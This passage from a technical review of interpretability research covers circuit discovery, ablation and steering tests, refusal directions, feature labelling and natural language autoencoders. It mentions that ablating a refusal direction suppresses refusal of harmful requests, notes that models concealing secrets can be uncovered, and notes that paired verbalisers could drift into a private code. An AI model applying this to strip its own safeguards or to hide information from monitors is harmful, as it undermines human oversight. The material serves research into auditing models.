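where $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit patched, $m(N)$ is the full model's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything patched. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole score. Since nobody knows how large a circuit should be, they ask each method for circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them, and combine the results in two ways:

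$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of edges kept. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is high when a method finds the parts that help with the task. CMD (circuit-model distance) is low when the circuits match the model, including parts such as the negative name movers that work against the right answer. Leaving those parts out can push $f$ above 1, so a method may get a high CPR with circuits that do the task better than the model. CMD is therefore more useful for finding out what a model does, and later whether training changed it.

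EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. On indirect object identification, its CMD was 0.04 or lower in all four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it scored 0.22 in the one model that Mueller and colleagues tested. Exact patching of every edge scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but a much worse 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples, and testing each edge separately may not predict the effect of closing thousands at once.

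The benchmark also has an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a round in which three teams entered eight methods. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR, 2.43 for name completion in GPT-2, against 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of the data to another. This cut the CMD on the same task from 0.03 to 0.02, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B the method scored 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a network that learns from circuits in other models and tasks instead of starting each search afresh. In preliminary tests it was about as good as the usual methods.

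Methods already achieve a nearly perfect CMD on tasks like name completion, but that doesn't mean they have found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues checked this by training a small model to use a circuit they had chosen in advance. They measured how often each method ranked an edge from the true circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuits in the benchmark's other models, which are ordinary language models with at most 8 billion parameters.

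### Several circuits for one behaviour

A behaviour may not have a single correct circuit. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. The penalty explains only part of this difference. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, just 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

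Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task that share few connections, all active in normal use. Their evidence could also support the weaker conclusion that many subsets of the model's parts are *able* to do the task. The smallest circuit they found has just three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had identified that head, number 7 in layer 10, as a negative name mover.

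A head that writes against names can still pick the right one, probably because, with its other inputs set to zero, it attends to every word equally and lowers the score of each name it finds. "John" occurs twice, so its score falls further, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the isolated parts produce the right name by a very different route from the one Wang and colleagues traced in the working model. Stricter requirements narrow the choice of circuit somewhat. When Chen and colleagues required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and not only to get the name right, the least similar pair of circuits from one search method shared 34% of their edges instead of 6%.

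Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret similar differences in another way. They studied a task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, then the beginning of it again, and has to continue it. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens in five small models, three times for each condition, and got 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained edges that the others lacked, but these extra edges also helped with common tokens, so they don't show that the model copies rare tokens in a special way. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. The tests probably weren't just too weak to find separate mechanisms, because they did detect a difference in small models trained to use two.

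The search method can affect which components are in a circuit more than the behaviour does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

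All these studies sample from an enormous number of possible circuits. Yavuz chose groups of neurons small enough to test every subset, using questions that take two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Between one and eight neurons were enough to switch the answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the results. The three models were small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

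This makes it hard to claim that training weakened "this circuit within here". Suppose a researcher finds a sycophancy circuit before training and another afterwards, and the two share a tenth of their edges. Two searches of the *same* model could easily have given that result. It is safer to repeat the search several times on the original model, keep the edges that turn up in most runs, and measure those same edges in the trained model. The researcher should also try each model's circuit in the other, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with common and rare tokens, because two circuits that look different may still do the same job.

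## Testing whether the circuit turns the behaviour on and off

A search produces a list of parts that seem to affect the score. To claim that these parts control the behaviour, researchers have to show that switching them off stops the behaviour and switching them on produces it. One successful patch isn't enough, because almost any large change to a model's activations will change some of its answers.

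### What a control claim has to pass

The obvious first test is to ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour fails. If it does, the circuit may be necessary for the behaviour. But the model may also have failed because it lost a tenth of its parts, and any other tenth would have done the same damage. Li and Subramani allow for this by also ablating a random set of parts:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(S_{\text{rand}}) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

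Here $\text{acc}(S)$ is the model's accuracy after the researchers set every unit in the circuit $S$ to zero, and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ is its accuracy with no units zeroed. $S_{\text{rand}}$ is a random set of units from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type. Suppose a model gets 90% of addition problems right, 80% without the random set and 20% without the circuit. The necessity is then 60/90, or 0.67. If removing the random set had also cut accuracy to 20%, the necessity would be zero, even though the model fails most addition problems without the circuit.

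To test sufficiency, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues did this in GPT-2, and their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's score. Researchers can also take a prompt on which the behaviour is absent and switch the circuit on by patching or steering, while the rest of the model runs normally. A circuit that relies on other parts of the model to read the prompt may pass this second test but fail the first.

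A circuit can be necessary for both an unwanted behaviour and a useful one. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, studied sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. They let the model answer a factual question correctly, then had the user object. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions, and on none after they ablated 20 neurons. They also tested 200 prompts in which the user's question contained a false claim. The model normally corrected the claim about half the time, but ablating 10 neurons cut this to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons produce second-guessing in general, not just sycophancy, which the first test alone could not have shown. Second-guessing is harmful when the model was right and useful when the user is wrong.

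The size of the effect should also depend on the size of the intervention. Doubling the activations of 10 neurons raised the correction rate on the 200 prompts from 52% to 88%. But the response doesn't have to be smooth. When Liu and colleagues removed neurons one at a time on a set of 16 prompts, the number of corrections fell from 14 to 13, then to 9, stayed at 9 for two more neurons, and then dropped to 4. Removing one neuron alone changed one answer and removing another alone changed two, but removing both changed five. Logits can shift well before the answer changes, so researchers learn more by recording both.

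Researchers also need to read the model's answers. When asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, the ablated model replied "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. A score comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" would count this as sycophancy. The neurons evidently affected how the answer began more than what the model could say about France.

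### Stable circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit that passes the necessity test stays the same from one example to the next, and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task from GPT-2, questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

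For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked a model's units and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They used attention heads and MLP layers as the units in one version and individual neurons in another, and ranked the units both by EAP-IG and by relevance patching. They then tested the circuits on 200 new examples.

Their measure of stability, reuse, is the average share of one example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the others:

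$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

$\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in performance on task $A$, in percentage points, when the researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. The gap compares how ablating different circuits affects the same task, so a task that gets worse under any ablation doesn't automatically look as if it depends on one specific circuit.

| Units | Ranking method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap |
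|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers found with EAP-IG were stable and necessary for the models' performance. But ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits shared most of their components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP layers and three heads appeared in all six circuits. One of those heads attended mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

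The two Gemma models are extreme cases. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers and no attention heads, so calling it a circuit for addition is questionable. Only about two MLP layers were left for a matching random set. High necessity in these models may therefore show little except that a language model can't work without its MLP layers. But Gemma doesn't account for the main result, because the average gap was also below 3 points in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads made up at least half of each circuit's components.

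Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. Ablating a task's circuit damaged that task much more than ablating another task's circuit did, but the circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on a typical example. This figure may make the circuits look less stable than they are. The top 10% is at least 22,900 neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject-verb agreement, so much of the top 10% may be noise. Li and Subramani got similar results with shorter lists of top neurons, but the shortest still contained over 2,000.

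Features from sparse autoencoders didn't solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where the researchers tried them. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits with a tenth as many units, but they were only slightly more stable. The result also doesn't depend on setting activations to zero. When Li and Subramani used average activations instead, the gaps under EAP-IG were 1.6 points for heads and MLP layers, and 36.1 points for neurons.

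The ranking method matters more. On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The table shows that the choice of method can also decide whether a circuit passes a test. Removing the coarse circuits that relevance patching found did only a little more damage than removing random components.

On the name task, testing only the shared circuit would have wrongly suggested that the features play no role in choosing the name. Ablating the task's neuron circuit didn't change the models' accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 autoencoder features shared by at least half the examples also left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the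 sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

These results make it doubtful that each behaviour has its own single circuit. Researchers find much the same circuit for unrelated behaviours when they study heads and MLP layers, but a somewhat different circuit for each example of one behaviour when they study neurons. Li and Subramani suggest that it might be better to define a circuit as a fuzzy set whose members vary with the input. If they are right, researchers testing whether training weakened a circuit should identify the important units on each prompt, as well as tracking a fixed list of units.

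Some tasks may have their own components even at the coarse level. The components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Shared components don't necessarily mean the search failed, since a model that reuses general-purpose operations might be expected to have them. None of the six tasks requires a long answer, so the study can't show how behaviours such as flattery work.

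### A default of declining to answer

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. Anthropic's researchers traced this answer with attribution graphs and found that the model seems to decline by default. Features that are active on any user request activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar people and known answers inhibit the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

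The graphs only suggested this account, so the researchers tested it by changing the features. When they turned up the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they turned the same features down on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". This is evidence that the features the circuit uses to turn the behaviour off can control it in both directions.

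The circuit also helps explain a mistake the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar even though the model couldn't recall his papers. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

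However, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the question about Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal activations to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. These interventions cover a few individual prompts, so they provide little evidence about how specific the effects are, such as whether changing the features would also affect answers unrelated to people.

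*Do I Know This Entity?* separately supports the general idea. It describes directions, found with sparse autoencoders, that detect whether a model recognises an athlete or a film and that causally affect the model's behaviour. This makes it less likely that the mechanism in Claude is specific to one model or one way of drawing graphs.

### A direction that changes the language

Liu and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine whether Qwen3-4B answers in English or Chinese. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between an English and a Chinese prompt by how strongly its output favours English or Chinese tokens. Some neurons scored highly, but ablating 50 of them had no effect. Even when they ablated 200 language neurons, no Chinese appeared in the English answers. The neurons reacted strongly to the language of the prompt but hardly influenced the language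 of the answer.

They applied the method to eight behaviours in this model. For six of them, including arithmetic and factual recall, ablating the 50 highest-scoring neurons had no effect. Ablation changed the score only for refusal and sycophancy. A search can therefore produce a ranking that looks equally convincing whether or not the top neurons control the behaviour.

For language, adding a direction to the residual stream worked much better:

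$$d = \bar w_{\text{Chinese}} - \bar w_{\text{English}}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha d$$

The vectors $\bar w$ come from the matrix that produces the logits, and each is an average over a few common tokens in one language. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding $d$ at layer 20 made the model answer in Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. Liu and colleagues counted a switch only if the answer had more than ten Chinese characters and was fluent and factually correct. In another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figure was 99.0%.

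The effect appeared suddenly at a strength of about 30 and levelled off above 40. Adding the direction in the first six layers wrecked the output, while adding it at layers 9 to 22 could change the language. Adding it from layer 24 on did nothing, presumably because the language was already determined by then.

However, the method worked on only 3 of the 19 models Liu and colleagues tried. They give three conditions for success. The model must have had bilingual training, a single direction must be able to represent the choice, and the last layer's contribution along that direction must be between 0.3 and 1.1 times what the stream already contains. They derived these conditions from the same 19 models, so nobody yet knows how well they predict success on other models. The second condition is also hard to check except by seeing whether steering works. And the ratio they list for language in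 Qwen3-4B, one of their successes, is 0.20, which is below their range. The model's ratio for refusal is within the range, so they may have meant that one.

The direction isn't perfectly specific either. At a strength of 50, the strength used to compare layers, it shifted the logit difference for refusal by about half. At strengths up to 30, it shifted refusal the other way. A researcher who measured side effects at one strength and generalised from that could be badly wrong about another.

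These results show that adding $d$ is enough to change the language in a few models, but not that the models normally choose a language this way. To show that they do, researchers would have to find that $d$ varies with the choice in ordinary use and that removing its usual contribution disrupts the choice.

### More than one direction for refusal

Refusal is the best-known case of control by a direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in aligned models, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages. Adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it suppresses refusal of harmful ones. The effect is also graded. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and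 moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by varying the strength of a refusal direction.

"A single direction mediates refusal" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that the model has no other. Later research supports only the first claim. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for other directions that affect refusal independently. Later layers could turn one direction into another even if the two are at right angles, so the search also required that ablating either direction barely change how far the model's activations point along the other. It found several such directions, each with a larger effect than random vectors, though the effect shrank as the search went on. The shrinking effect could mean that the model has only a few independent mechanisms, or that each added requirement made the search harder.

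Recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it doesn't refuse. Researchers may therefore learn little about how the model judges requests from a circuit for refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or harmless but alarmingly worded. For each kind, they computed a direction by subtracting average activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. It was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and it was close to 0 for some pairs.

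Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. As the steering strength increased, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing information or deflecting the question. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others particular to a topic or style. Adding any of the directions probably activates enough of the core features to produce a refusal.

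Ablation revealed differences between types of refusal that steering had not. Removing the direction for harmful requests greatly reduced refusals on safety grounds, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so something else must contribute to those refusals.

The direction makes refusal more or less likely, but the joint rise in refusals suggests that it doesn't make the model better at telling which requests to refuse. Zahraei and colleagues report a candidate feature in Tulu-3-8B, an open model, that has a more specific effect. It suppressed answers to sensitive survey questions and had no effect on neutral ones across 60 random seeds.

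### How the tests can mislead

A circuit that the model normally uses can fail the necessity test if the model has a backup. Suppose one path adds $a$ to the score for the right answer and another path makes up any shortfall below 3:

$$y = a + b, \qquad b = \max(0,\ 3 - a)$$

Either path can produce the full score. In normal use, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0. If a researcher ablates the first path, $b$ rises to 3 and the score doesn't change, so the path looks unnecessary. Ablating the second path alone also changes nothing, because it was already inactive. Only ablating both brings the score down to 0. The backup name movers in GPT-2 behaved in roughly this way. This hydra effect is also called self-repair, though nothing is repaired in the usual sense, since the second path only responds to a different input.

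The researcher can measure what the first path normally contributes by ablating it while holding $b$ at its usual value of 0, which makes the score fall from 3 to 0. A backup can hide the effect of training in the same way. If training halves $a$ to 1.5, $b$ rises to 1.5 and the score stays at 3.

Patching can also create the opposite error, making a direction seem to control a behaviour when the model never uses it. Take the subject-verb task again, with a score of 3 for "The parents" and −1 for "The parent". Suppose two numbers in some layer's activation are $(1, 0)$ on the plural prompt and $(-1, 0)$ on the singular one. The first number tracks the subject, but no later layer uses it. Later layers multiply the second number by 4 and add the result to the score, but in normal use that number is always 0, so it adds nothing. The information that decides the verb reaches the score by another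 route.

Now a researcher patches along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, taking the part of the activation that lies along it from the plural prompt and leaving the rest of the singular activation in place:

$$(-0.5,\ 0.5) + (0.5,\ 0.5) = (0,\ 1)$$

The second number is now 1, which adds 4 to the score and raises it from −1 to 3. The patch has closed the entire gap by activating a dormant path. Ablating the same direction on the plural prompt turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$ and lowers the score from 3 to 1, so a necessity test would seem to confirm the result.

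Patching both numbers at once puts $(1, 0)$ into the singular run. The second number stays at 0, so the score doesn't change. If patching part of an activation has a much larger effect than patching all of it, researchers should suspect a dormant path. They can also check whether the patched activation occurs naturally, which $(0, 1)$ never does in this example.

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will stop it from flattering users, because it will no longer be able to write coherent sentences. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, doubling the activations of a few neurons improved the model's corrections, but multiplying them by five made its text less coherent. To avoid mistaking this damage for control of the behaviour, researchers can test unrelated tasks at the same strength, read the outputs, and steer with random vectors of the same length. Switching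 a behaviour on is usually more convincing than switching it off, since random damage can easily remove flattery but is very unlikely to produce a correct answer in fluent Chinese.

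## Describing what the circuit does

A researcher with a circuit that passes these tests can turn the behaviour on and off, but may still not know what the circuit computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to describe a component, by what makes it activate or by what it does to the rest of the model. Researchers usually name a feature only for what makes it activate.

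### Labels from examples

To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. Someone who reads twenty of these passages and finds skiers, sprinters and medal ceremonies might label the feature "Olympic athletes". Since a model has far more features than people can inspect, researchers usually have another language model read the passages and write the label. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, includes such labels.

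Some features shouldn't be labelled. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a labelling method, includes instructions for a judge model that filters them out. The judge must focus on the words where the feature peaks, be wary of labels such as "things" and "important words", and reject a feature that peaks on unrelated meanings, even if the surrounding passages look alike.

In the standard test of a label, researchers give a second model the label and some new passages, but not the feature's activations, and have it predict where the feature will be active. They then compare the predictions with the real activations.

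Top examples can't show that a feature's label is too broad, because they include only passages on which the feature was active. If a feature is labelled "Olympic athletes" but is inactive on some passages about them, those passages will never be among the top examples. To find them, researchers have to collect text that fits the label and check whether the feature is active on it.

Researchers often merge features with similar labels into one node of an attribution graph, such as "Texas". Giving the group one name adds the claim that its members do the same job. One "Texas" feature might promote the names of cities and another the names of politicians, and an experiment that turns the whole group up or down wouldn't distinguish them. Researchers can check by changing the members one at a time.

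### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even experts often give different features the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that experts annotated by hand in two small models. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and applied "plural nouns" to 101 features. Knowing a feature's label would typically narrow it down to about seven candidates. Even if all these labels are accurate, they wouldn't show that training had replaced one plural-noun feature with another.

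A label can also be too broad, so that the feature doesn't respond to much of the text the label describes. Serbian is useful for testing this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and looked up labels for features in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Karne kept features that were active on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described a topic. Such a feature presumably tracks meaning, so it should respond to the Serbian too.

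One of these features, in layer 40, has the label "Olympic athletes". A second labelling model produced "Olympic athletes and comebacks". The feature was active for a sentence about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired Polish skier, in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin letters, but inactive for the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic. Karne checked a sample of features with such misses and found their labels largely accurate on their own top examples, so the label wasn't chosen carelessly. It may still be slightly too narrow, because a visually impaired skier is more likely to compete in the Paralympics.

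Across all the features that Karne kept, these are the shares of cases in which a feature was inactive on a version of its sentence:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between Serbian and the other languages is partly a selection effect, because Karne chose features that were already active in English and Russian. Neither selection nor meaning explains the gap between the two scripts. Karne suspects that the model saw little Serbian Cyrillic in training. Some of the misses may be features that were active on an earlier word, since Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence. In other cases, a more general feature may have been active instead. Still, an auditor who relied on a "deception" feature with the same weakness could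 miss deception in Serbian, and the label wouldn't indicate that weakness.

### The words a part promotes

Researchers can also describe a part by its effect on the output. The logit lens takes the matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the last layer's residual stream into logits, and applies it to an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The highest-scoring tokens are roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Replacing $h_\ell$ with a feature's direction $\phi$ gives the tokens that the feature promotes. If "Austin" and "Sacramento" score highest, one might call it a "say a capital" feature.

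The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one, so it often returns nonsense in early layers. The tuned lens corrects for this with a conversion for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. But as Barez and colleagues point out, a conversion trained this way may skip the intermediate steps that researchers want to see.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a correction that doesn't involve training. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the last layer at that position and later ones. They average these rates of change over positions and 1,000 prompts:

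$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial h_L(s_i)}{\partial h_\ell(t_i)}, \qquad \text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Each of the $N$ terms pairs a position $t_i$ in some prompt with the same or a later position $s_i$. $L$ is the last layer, and "norm" rescales the vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ is an average Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name. On a single prompt, the rates of change would reflect both the model's general tendency to say a word and how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging leaves mostly the general tendency. The output is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

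Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, a small store that many separate processes can read. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

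To test the lens, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an equivalent amount of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

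To test whether any direction that encodes "spider" would work as well, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each middle step from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-space part at its normal value.

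### Labels that fit the inputs but not the effect

A good label for part of a circuit should predict what will and won't change when researchers alter that part. A label based on examples can fail to do this. For instance, "names mentioned earlier" would fit the inputs of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, but a reader would probably guess the opposite of their real effect.

In one of the J-space experiments, the effect of changing a representation depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. For Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in. When they asked for a famous author in that language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage,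 however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The label "this text is Spanish" is correct in every case, but it would lead someone to predict the wrong continuation after the swap.

In another experiment, the lens had no label for information that the model was using. Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers, and a swap that should have turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the count, the lens did show numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The lens evidently finds information that the model is ready to report, which is only part of what it uses. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

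### Putting activations into sentences

A list of words leaves out how the words relate. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whose legs the model is counting. Several newer methods therefore have a language model describe an activation in sentences.

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. The researcher writes a prompt of repeated items, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", replaces the activation at the question mark with the one being studied, and reads what the model writes next. But the model was not trained on activations copied from one layer into another, so its output may misrepresent what the activation contains.

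LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. According to Barez and colleagues, Pan and colleagues start with prompts that contain an instruction, such as to answer with a touch of triumphant hubris, and store an activation from each. For every activation, another model writes a question about how the assistant will behave, along with the correct answer. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model, the verbaliser, to answer the question from the activation. Later versions called activation oracles learn from more varied data and can answer questions on almost any subject.

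A verbaliser can give the right answer without analysing the activation much. It might work out roughly what the original prompt was, then answer as anyone who had read it would. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common. A fairer test uses information that isn't in the text. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), activation oracles have passed such a test by recovering secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that its conversations didn't reveal.

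All these verbalisers need training examples for which somebody already knows what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from $z$ alone. Training reduces the average error:

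$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. The formula doesn't require $z$ to make sense, so the two could end up using a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60 to 80% by the end of training.

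Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model would go on to use. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some of the lines were odd.

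The descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes are usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

Two other studies support the view that the descriptions contain more than the model would say. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B, an open model, usually guessed the writer's native language better from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the essay itself, and did so for almost all of 32 ways of asking. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues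 (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers recovered the word for most of the models by describing the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version.

However, none of this shows that the model uses the information, and the training doesn't reward the verbaliser for finding out whether it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can pick out an activation without explaining it. This is plausible because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's own early layers, so it could recompute much the same activation from a good enough summary of the prompt. A description could therefore score well just by restating the prompt.

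### Computations with no short label

Sometimes the trouble isn't with the labelling method. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Instead of carrying digits, it used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. To see what this does to labels, take a clock with 113 hours and suppose that a feature responds to the number $a$ with an activation of

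$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 5a}{113}\right)$$

The five numbers that activate it most are 0, 45, 68, 23 and 90. A labelling model that saw only these would have little to go on, and "assorted numbers" would be useless for predicting the feature's activity. The formula predicts it exactly, but to see what the feature is for, one also has to know how waves combine:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

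The model can get a wave for the sum of $a$ and $b$ by multiplying waves for $a$ and $b$. This is a good description of the circuit, but it takes a paragraph and some trigonometry, so it can't fit in a label for a single feature.

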